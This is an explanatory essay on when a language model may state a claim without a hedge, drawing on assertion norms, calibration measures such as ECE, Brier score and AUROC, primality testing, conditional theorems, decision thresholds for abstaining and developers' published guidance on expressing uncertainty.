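# When a language model should state a mathematical or factual claim as certain

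## What it means for a model to state a claim as certain

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a model answers a question, its wording affects how sure the reader is of the claim. A student who reads "this theorem has a proof" will use the theorem, but one who reads "this theorem is probably true" may look it up first. It is difficult to decide when a model may leave out the "probably".

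One example is the question "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

If a model answers, "Yes, the Riemann hypothesis is true," it makes a flat assertion, a claim with no qualification. Readers take the claim as certain and may build on it without checking. If the model answers, "The Riemann hypothesis is probably true," the word "probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim. Readers still get an answer, but they also learn that it is uncertain enough to be worth checking. If the model answers, "I don't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true," it abstains, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing.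 Readers then have no answer to act on and have a reason to ask elsewhere.

The hedged answer was the best of these on November 19, 2026, but two days later the unhedged one was. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model, in 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

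### Truth, evidence, internal confidence and expressed confidence

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it was already true in 1859, and only the evidence for it changed in November. A week before the proof, a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, described a project that had verified the hypothesis by computer up to a height of 10^8 along the critical line. The project took 240,000 hours of processor time and left infinitely many zeros untested. When the proof appeared on November 20, the evidence became stronger but was hard to weigh, because people claim proofs of the hypothesis every year and, as Maier points out, almost all of them are wrong. A careful answer that day would have mentioned the new proof without stating the hypothesis as certain.

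A model's internal confidence is also a separate matter. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, which researchers use as one sign of the model's confidence in it. When an answer can be worded in many ways, they can instead sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and see how the answers are spread across the groups. Neither measure directly reflects the state of the evidence. A model whose training data ended in October 2026 has no information about Alpöge's proof, so its internal confidence in the hypothesis will not change unless it looks the matter up.

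The wording of a claim also expresses a degree of confidence, and both people and models sometimes express more or less than their evidence supports. Alpöge had computer-checkable code when announcing the proof but still wrote "I believe I have". Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, remarked that the word "believe" conveyed some real doubt, though less than it would have a few years ago.

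Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list three places to look for a model's confidence: its token probabilities, its verbalized confidence (stated in words or as a number, such as "I am 80% sure"), and its behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer. Ordinary users never see the token probabilities, so they judge an answer's reliability from the text.

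These signals can disagree about the same answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, had GPT-4.1 pick puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions. Its token probabilities for the pieces it picked averaged 0.97. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, it gave its own pick 0.55 on average. It had picked correctly 53% of the time, so in this task its stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy than its token probabilities were. Stated confidence is not always the more accurate of the two, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two signals across 30 models and found an average item-by-item correlation of only 0.135, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together exactly. A correlation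 this low means that neither signal can be reliably inferred from the other, though it does not show which one is wrong.

### Why a plain sentence reads as certain

The sentence "The Riemann hypothesis is true" conveys certainty to readers without mentioning it, and philosophers have explained much of why. *Knowledge Norms*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces to G. E. Moore and others the view that asserting something represents the speaker as knowing it. Everyday conversation supports this view. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, and "I never claimed to know" is a poor defence against it. A speaker who answers "well, I think so" has clearly backed down. "John is in his office, I know" also sounds redundant, while "John is in his office, I believe" does not, presumably because the plain sentence already conveys that the speaker knows.

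Before the draw, any given ticket in a large lottery is overwhelmingly likely to lose. Many people still find it improper to say without qualification that the ticket will lose, but accept "it will almost certainly lose". If they are right, a high probability, however high, is not enough by itself to justify an unqualified claim.

Philosophers disagree about when a speaker may assert something. Timothy Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know. Critics find that too strict and require only that the claim be true, or that the evidence make it reasonable to believe. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet argues for a stricter standard than knowledge, which requires that the claim be certain given the evidence. He distinguishes this from feeling sure and lets the standard vary with context. The distinction also applies to language models, whose internal confidence can be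 high without any evidence behind it.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models grasp the rule, using sentences modelled on Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to vouch for one's belief in it. Most of the models rated these sentences much as people do, as worse than ordinary sentences but better than outright contradictions. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning on and 40 with it off. But in further tests, what a model would assert in a given situation did not match what it inferred from somebody else's assertion, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned Moore's paradox by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude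 that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. A model can therefore judge assertions much as people do without following the rule in its own answers.

People disagree about whether a model has beliefs to vouch for, but the practical problem arises either way, because readers infer reliability from the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain openings, with no marker of certainty or doubt, about as often. With openings such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.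 The sample was small, but the result is cleaner in one respect because the participants never saw an actual answer and had only the wording to go on.

In a larger study, Poelitz and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how confident the puzzle-playing AI sounded. Messages that described the chosen piece without any hedge averaged 85.7, even though they never claimed to be sure. For a second group, the researchers added hedges to some of the messages about wrong moves, and the average fell to 58.5. The AI had picked the right piece on only 36% of the moves in this study.

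Words of certainty may be a poor guide to certainty. In The Pile, a large text collection used for training models, phrases such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions, according to *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023). People who know the answer mostly state it without such phrases. Similarly, the prompt used to score the confidence of a model's prose in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rates a short, decisive answer with no hedge near 100 out of 100. It rates an abstention near 0, with a sensible exception for one that firmly states that the information is insufficient. "Nobody has proved this either way" declines the question, but it is also a flat assertion about the evidence and needs support like any other.

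### Measuring the match between confidence and truth

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example: a model that assigns 80% confidence to its answers should be right on 80% of them. Because calibration is a property of a batch of claims, a model that gives 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores don't show which answers are wrong.

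The commonest measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of claims in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of claims. A value of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The absolute value removes the sign of the error, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

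The Brier score works claim by claim. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that states 50% every time scores 0.25. Some papers use another version for multiple-choice questions, which adds up the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) notes that blind guessing among four options scores 0.75 on that scale. Brier scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version.

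AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking ability: whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones, whatever the numbers. With $s^+$ the confidence of a randomly drawn true claim and $s^-$ that of a randomly drawn false one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^+>s^-)$$

with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that the true claim of the pair carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 a perfect ranking.

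Suppose a model makes ten claims, gives each a 90% probability of being true, and is right on six. All ten fall in one bin, so the ECE is $0.90-0.60=0.30$. The squared error is $(0.9-1)^2=0.01$ for each true claim and $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$ for each false one, so the Brier score is $(6\times0.01+4\times0.81)/10=0.33$. If the model had given each claim 60%, the squared errors would have been 0.16 and 0.36, and the Brier score would have been 0.24.

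No other single number would have done better than 60%. If a share $a$ of the claims is true and the model gives every claim the same confidence $q$, its Brier score is

$$a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2=(q-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The term $a(1-a)$, here 0.24, does not depend on what the model states. The other term, here $0.3^2=0.09$, is the penalty for misstating its accuracy, and it is zero only when $q=a$. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because stating the true probability minimizes the expected score.

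To get below 0.24 the model must tell its claims apart. The table compares five ways of stating confidence in the same ten claims.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion of all ten, read as 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four true), 40% on five (two true) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
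| 95% on the six true claims, 85% on the four false ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

A model that states every claim as certain gets a Brier score equal to its error rate and doesn't help the reader tell right claims from wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, giving every claim 60% confidence brings its ECE to zero but still doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can drive its ECE towards zero this way, by always stating its overall accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside the Brier score and ECE for the same reason.

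Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure in deployment because it ignores whether a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. They are right for readers who take "85%" at face value. But the model that gave 95% to its true claims and 85% to its false ones is easier to correct than one that gives 60% to everything. An engineer who has seen the first model's record can set a cut-off at 90% and let through only the true claims, while no cut-off can separate the second model's true claims from its false ones.

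*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) leaves abstentions out of the ECE and counts them as zero confidence in the AUROC. A model can then improve its ECE by declining questions on which it would have been overconfident. A designer may want this, but the ECE means little without the share of questions the model answered.

### What can stand behind a single claim

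A good calibration record describes a model's claims as a group, so deciding whether the model may state a particular claim as certain requires knowing what supports that claim. A claim is formally checkable if a computer can verify its proof step by step. Proof assistants such as Lean, the program used for the Riemann check, do this by accepting a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. A claim is empirically settled if evidence and expert agreement leave it in no serious doubt, as with the claim that DNA carries hereditary information. A claim is heuristically likely if patterns, partial tests or expert opinion favour it but nobody has proved or settled it, as with the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026.

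## Sorting a claim by the support it has

These descriptions can overlap, and a claim can quickly move from one to another. A model, or a person judging its answer, can sort a claim by asking four questions in order.

1. Could a computation or a formal proof decide the claim? One could decide "1,000,003 is prime", but not "aspirin lowers fever".
2. If one could, has one done so? If it has, the model may assert the claim flatly, or deny it flatly if the answer went the other way.
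3. If no computation or proof could decide the claim, do evidence and expert agreement leave it in no serious doubt? They do for aspirin, so the model may again be flat.
4. Otherwise, what makes the claim likely? The model hedges and names the support, such as a partial test or expert opinion. If it has no support to name, it abstains.

An unproved mathematical claim goes straight from question 2 to question 4. Mathematicians don't treat a conjecture as settled however much evidence favours it, and the failed patterns below show why. An informal proof, meaning one written in ordinary mathematical language for people to read, also counts at question 2 once experts have checked it.

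It is easy to run the first two questions together. A composite number (a whole number above 1 that is not prime) always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, as Gerbessiotis (2026), in *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science*, proves. Dividing 1,000,003 by the 168 primes below 1,000 therefore decides whether it is prime, and a computer can do that in an instant. But a model that answers "yes, it's prime" without dividing has only its memory of similar text behind the answer. The claim is checkable, but the model hasn't checked it. (None of the 168 primes divides it, so the answer happens to be right.)

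### A prime without a proof

Trial division is too slow for the primes that cryptography uses, which have hundreds of digits, so programs mostly use the Miller-Rabin test instead. In each round of testing an odd number $n$, the program writes $n-1=2^s d$ with $d$ odd, picks a random base $a$ between 2 and $n-2$, and computes the remainder when $a^d$ is divided by $n$. The number passes the round if the remainder is 1 or $n-1$, or if squaring it modulo $n$ up to $s-1$ times produces $n-1$. Every prime passes every round, so a number that fails one is certainly composite.

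When $n=91$, we have $n-1=2\times45$. With base 2, $2^{45}$ leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 91, so 91 fails the test and must be composite, although the test does not find its factors, 7 and 13. With base 9, the remainder is 1, so 91 passes. It passes with 16 of the 88 possible bases.

Michael Rabin and Louis Monier proved in 1980 that no odd composite number passes the Miller–Rabin test for more than a quarter of the bases. If a program picks its bases independently and at random, an odd composite number passes 40 rounds with probability at most $4^{-40}$, or about $8\times10^{-25}$. Programmers call a number that passes all 40 rounds "prime", though nobody has proved that it is.

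The bound is not the probability that the number is composite. It is the probability of passing for a number that is composite, whereas a reader wants the probability of being composite for a number that has passed. Getting from one to the other requires knowing how common primes were among the candidates. Near $n$, about one whole number in $\ln n$ is prime. For a number drawn at random from that range, Bayes' theorem gives

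$$P(\text{composite}\mid\text{passes }t\text{ rounds})\;\le\;\frac{4^{-t}\,(1-1/\ln n)}{1/\ln n}\;=\;\frac{\ln n-1}{4^{t}}$$

For a number of 1,024 bits, $\ln n$ is about 710. A composite number has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing five rounds, but the chance that a number that has passed them is composite is bounded only by 0.69. After 40 rounds that bound falls to about $6\times10^{-22}$, still about 700 times the $4^{-40}$ bound on a composite passing. For four rounds, *Finding Large Primes* (2017) uses a similar calculation and gives only 32% confidence that a random number that passes is prime, or 91% if the program first throws out the obvious composites.

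*Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (Einsele and Paterson, 2023) explains the same mistake for a related test. If the candidates include far fewer primes than composites that pass the test, most numbers that pass are composite. In the extreme case, if someone tests only products of two large primes, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds it passes.

For random candidates, the error probability is much lower than these bounds, because most composites fail the test for far more than three quarters of the bases. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, proved that a random odd 600-bit number that passes a single round is composite with probability at most $2^{-75}$, which is not far from $4^{-40} = 2^{-80}$.

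A number from an unknown source may have been built to pass a primality test. In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Paterson, Somorovsky and two co-authors constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, declared prime with probability 1/16 on its default settings, which is the worst case for two random rounds of the test. A test that always uses the same bases can be fooled every time. François Arnault published a 397-digit composite in 1995 that passes for every base below 307, and the algebra program Maple reported it as prime because it always used the bases 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. When a number's source is unknown, the strongest claim a model can state as certain is that, if the number were composite, it would have had at most a $4^{-40}$ chance of passing 40 random rounds.

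The Miller-Rabin test can prove that a 20-digit number is prime, but it gives only strong evidence for a 300-digit one. Mathematicians have shown that no composite number below about $3.3\times10^{24}$ passes the test for all 13 prime bases from 2 to 41, so a number in that range that passes for all of them must be prime. For larger numbers, slower algorithms can decide whether a number is prime with no chance of error.

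The kinds of support therefore can't be ranked from weak to strong. A random 300-digit number that has passed 40 rounds of a primality test is only "heuristically likely" to be prime, yet the chance of error is smaller than for many theorems with an informal proof. For example, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that had no formal proofs after a sign error came to light. And "DNA carries hereditary information" has no proof, but nobody seriously doubts it. The kind of support determines whether a model should say "proved", "tested" or "observed", but the model has to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be wrong.

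### Patterns that held for a very long time

Passing forty rounds of a randomized primality test is persuasive evidence that a number is prime, because a theorem limits how often a composite can pass and the bases are a random sample. A numerical pattern is usually weaker evidence, because mathematicians test the smallest cases first and no theorem guarantees that larger ones behave the same way. Testing can refute a claim about all numbers by finding a single counterexample, but it can't prove the claim.

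George Pólya noticed one such pattern in 1919. Some whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three) and others have an even number. Pólya conjectured that if you count the whole numbers up to any point from 2 onwards, those with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. The pattern holds for more than 900 million numbers before first failing at 906,150,257.

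The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, is about a score assigned to each positive whole number. The score is 0 if the number is divisible by the square of a prime, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture says that, for every $x$ above 1, the sum of the scores up to $x$ is less than $\sqrt{x}$ in absolute value. Computers have confirmed this for every $x$ up to $10^{16}$, and past the first few hundred numbers the sum never exceeded 60% of $\sqrt{x}$ in absolute value. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Their proof gave no specific $x$ at which it fails, but later work showed that it fails for some $x$ below $e^{1.59\times10^{40}}$, a number with about $7\times10^{39}$ digits.

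The third pattern concerns $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$, and the logarithmic integral $\mathrm{li}(x)$, a formula that approximates it. For every $x$ from 2 to $10^{19}$, $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is larger than $\pi(x)$. But John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the sign of $\mathrm{li}(x)-\pi(x)$ changes infinitely often. Later mathematicians located a region near $1.4\times10^{316}$ where $\pi(x)$ is larger, though it may not be the first.

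Littlewood's proof also helps explain why the computations were so misleading. The ratio of the swings he found to the formula's usual lead grows only in proportion to $\ln\ln\ln x$, which is about 1.3 at $10^{19}$ and only 1.9 at $10^{316}$. Going from a million cases to a billion therefore adds much less information than it seems to.

Numerical evidence still counts for something. It supports the Riemann hypothesis, for example, which remains unproven. A model can avoid overstating such evidence by asserting only what the computation established. It can say without a hedge that $\mathrm{li}(x)$ exceeds $\pi(x)$ for every $x$ from 2 to $10^{19}$.

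### When the experts expected 2

Expert opinion can mislead in the same way. Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices (square grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the smallest power of $n$ that any method can approach. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that $\omega$ is at most about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered that bound to about 2.371. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. Maier notes that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

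In October 2026 OpenAI proved that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, and on November 24 it proved that $\omega$ is at least 9/4, so the expected answer was wrong.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls often hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. He doubted them because he had seen no strong argument for or against it. When experts agree, a useful test for a model is whether somebody could state an argument behind the agreement. Fifty years of falling upper bounds showed that better methods existed, but not where the improvement would stop. Before October, a model could correctly have said that many experts expected the exponent to be 2, but stating that it was 2 was never warranted.

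The weeks between the two proofs also show why the exact claim matters. The claim that the exponent is at most 9/4 was proved in October, and people soon checked it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an independent proof, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presented the argument for other researchers. Whether the exponent is exactly 9/4 was still an open question. Three other mathematicians had shown that OpenAI's kind of argument could not do better than 9/4, but, as Maier points out, that was a limit on the method, not on all algorithms.

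Even "OpenAI found a faster algorithm" would have been slightly too strong. According to Pass, OpenAI's October proof was non-constructive, meaning it showed that a faster algorithm must exist without giving one. Pass and Shpilka supplied explicit algorithms.

The November proof came with Lean code, so it could be checked from the first day. Maier, writing on November 30, had read the formal statement but had not run the check. By December 5, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) had rebuilt all 592 files of the proof and passed them through two independent checking programs. An outsider had now checked the claim too, so "the exponent is 9/4" needs no hedge.

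The same paper also states that, for every $n$, multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. The Lean code does not cover this bound, so only the informal proof supports it. A model that has read that the paper is "formally verified" should not describe every result in it that way.

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson wrote on November 25 that a proof now seemed "not far", but nobody had one yet. A model can report that most experts believe the conjecture, but should add that it is unproven.

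### Splitting conditional and mixed claims

Mathematicians often prove results of the form "if H is true, then T is true", where H is a hypothesis that nobody has proved. A model can state the whole "if" sentence as certain because mathematicians have proved it. The model should hedge when it states T alone, until somebody proves H or proves T without assuming H.

Gary Miller's original 1976 primality test, which uses no randomness, is a good example. In a form that Eric Bach later sharpened, it tries every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$, about a million for a 1,024-bit number. A number that passes for every base is prime if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function. Until November 2026, a model had to include that condition when stating the result. It no longer does, because Alpöge's proof also covers this hypothesis, and *Alpöge/Claude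 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a complete machine check with no errors.

A model has to check which hypothesis a result depends on, because mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for several different statements. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, assuming the hypothesis for another family, the Dedekind zeta functions, that there are infinitely many primes $p$ for which the powers of 2 leave every possible non-zero remainder on division by $p$. The November theorems do not cover all the functions that his argument needs, so a model still has to state his result as conditional.

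Some results depend on more than one assumption. Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that $\pi(x)$ exceeds $\mathrm{li}(x)$ for only about 0.00000026 of all $x$, measured on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis and that no simple equations link the heights of the zeta function's zeros. The November proof removes only the first assumption.

A false premise does not make the conclusion false. The Mertens conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, but the conjecture is false, and the Riemann hypothesis has been neither proved nor disproved.

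A claim that applies a theorem to the world also depends on whether the theorem's assumptions hold there. Suppose a model states, "The chance that this server's 600-bit prime is really composite is at most $2^{-75}$." This bound comes from a theorem by Damgård and colleagues, which assumes that the program draws its candidates and bases uniformly at random. Whether this server does so has to be checked empirically. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its random number generator is faulty, the chance of a composite is at most about $0.001+2^{-75}$, and the theorem's contribution is negligible. The model can state the theorem as certain, but its confidence in the claim about the server should match the evidence that the generator works.

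A theorem may also be about a different quantity from the one a reader cares about. The 9/4 result is about the number of arithmetic operations needed as matrices grow without limit. The proof doesn't support the claim that "this will make computers faster", and Maier expects it to make no difference to practical computing.

Go Check Yourself labels the parts of its audit as proved, computed, cited, claimed or open. It also proved a new theorem that starts from one of OpenAI's, and labelled the new theorem "conditional" on OpenAI's even though the audit had rebuilt the proof of OpenAI's theorem. A model can do something similar in prose by wording each part of a claim to match its support, and stating the conclusion only as strongly as the weakest part. The table applies this to ten claims, as things stood in early December 2026.

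| Claim | Support | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|
| 91 is composite | A computation anyone can repeat | "91 is composite: it is 7 × 13." |
| This random 1,024-bit number is prime | 40 Miller-Rabin rounds with random bases; no proof | "This number is almost certainly prime. It passed 40 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test." |
| The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | A formal proof, which outsiders have checked | "The exponent is 9/4." |
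| Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions | An informal proof that the Lean code does not cover | "OpenAI's paper gives a proof of this bound, but the formal check does not cover it." |
| The primes first overtake $\mathrm{li}(x)$ near $1.4\times10^{316}$ | A proof that they are ahead there; none that it is the first time | "The primes are ahead near $1.4\times10^{316}$, and possibly earlier." |
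| P ≠ NP | Expert opinion | "Most experts believe it, but nobody has proved it." |
| DNA carries hereditary information | Evidence and expert agreement | "DNA carries hereditary information." |
| A number that passes Miller's test for every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$ is prime | A conditional theorem, and a formal proof of its condition | "Such a number is prime." |
| The powers of 2 leave every non-zero remainder for infinitely many primes | A theorem conditional on a hypothesis that the November proof does not cover | "This is true if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds for Dedekind zeta functions." |
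| The 9/4 result will make computers faster | A theorem about a different quantity | "The result is about very large matrices and gives no reason to expect faster computers." |

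## How sure a model must be, and which words say so

The wordings in that table are for a model that is going to answer. Whether it should answer at all depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad a mistake would be.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests that makes this precise. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

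$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence $p$ exceeds $t$, so the model should abstain unless $p>t$. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, answering scores an average of $0.80-0.20\times9=-1.0$ points, so the model should abstain. It should answer at 95% confidence, where the average is $0.95-0.05\times9=+0.5$.

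A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.75 to a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). With a threshold of 0 there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing can only help the score. Most tests of language models work this way. A designer can also calculate the threshold from the harm an error does. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is $k/(k+1)$, so a model needs 99% confidence when the harm is 99 times the good.

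Kalai and colleagues want examiners to print the threshold in every question, because otherwise no model can be best for every examiner. Users rarely state one, so the model's training in effect supplies it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this threshold for Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google. At about 39% confidence, Gemma was as likely to abstain as to answer. That would be the right threshold if a wrong answer lost only 0.63 points, a penalty too lenient for most factual questions. When the researchers stated a threshold, Gemma gave too little weight to its own confidence, which had to rise by about 15 percentage points to offset a 10-point rise in the threshold. Writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" in a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will apply a 90% threshold.

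### When to drop the hedge

The test rule does not cover hedged answers. In its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

How sure a model must be depends on the size of the gaps between ranks, and the ranking gives only their order. The table gives illustrative numbers for these gaps for a low-stakes question about when a museum closes and a high-stakes one about whether a patient can safely take ibuprofen with a particular blood-pressure tablet.

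| Outcome | Museum hours | Ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stated flatly | 1 | 1 |
| Right, hedged | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | −0.4 | −2 |
| Wrong, stated flatly | −1 | −20 |

A hedge leads some readers to check the answer, which makes a right answer less useful because checking takes time, and a wrong answer less harmful because they may catch the mistake. Suppose the model is 95% sure. For the museum, a flat answer has an expected score of $0.95-0.05\times1=0.90$ and a hedged one $0.95\times0.8-0.05\times0.4=0.74$, so the model should not hedge. For ibuprofen, a flat answer scores $0.95-0.05\times20=-0.05$, which is worse than not answering, and a hedged one scores $0.95\times0.8-0.05\times2=0.66$, so it should hedge.

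To get the general rule, let $h$ be the value of a hedged right answer, $w$ the cost of a hedged wrong one and $W$ the cost of a flat wrong one. Hedging beats abstaining when

$$p>\frac{w}{w+h}$$

and flat assertion beats hedging when

$$p>\frac{W-w}{(W-w)+(1-h)}$$

With these numbers, a model should hedge about the museum when its confidence is between 33% and 75%, and answer without a hedge above that. For ibuprofen, it should abstain below 71% and hedge from there up to about 99%.

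How sure a model must be to state a claim without a hedge depends heavily on how much the hedge burdens the reader. A long disclaimer might well carry a penalty of 0.2 points, but "I think it closes at six" carries almost none. If the penalty falls to 0.02, the confidence needed to state the museum's closing time without a hedge rises from 75% to 97%. A short hedge is therefore usually worth including when the model has real doubt, even on trivial questions.

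The benefit of hedging depends on readers paying attention to the hedges. If readers ignored them completely, a hedged answer would have the same value as an unhedged one, and the model could protect readers only by abstaining. For ibuprofen, it would then have to abstain whenever its confidence was below $20/21$, or about 95%.

All of this assumes that $p$ is the true chance of being right. A model that overestimates $p$ will state claims without hedging too often, even if its designer has set the threshold carefully.

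### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec gives the rule of thumb that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The model should weigh how unsure it is and how much harm a wrong answer could do, which are also the inputs to the threshold rule. The words "or should" extend the rule to users who would act on a doubtful medical answer without a second thought.

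Two of OpenAI's examples concern MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a standard program computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may state it from memory without hedging. Adding "If I remember correctly" to the right answer counts as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is much rarer. Although the question looks almost identical, the model has no good support for an answer, so it should say it isn't sure and suggest a tool that computes hashes. Giving a wrong hash breaks the guidance even with "I believe" in front of it, though giving it without the hedge is worse.

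These passages come from the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 18, 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes list no change to the advice on uncertainty, but they also mention small edits without describing them.

OpenAI classes this advice as a guideline, which the context of a conversation can override. Its rule against misleading users is harder to override, because only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). So a user's casual tone may justify fewer hedges, but not claims that the model has reason to think false.

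OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a description of how its models behave and partly a target for them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the whole document and found that compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those scores cover tone, safety and much else besides hedging, so a model could score well overall and still hedge badly.

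Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone.

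A model can report its confidence accurately and still mislead readers, because that confidence may not be justified by the evidence. For example, a model might be 97% confident in answers it gets right only half the time, and report "97%". An evaluator who checks only whether the model's words match its internal confidence will miss this error.

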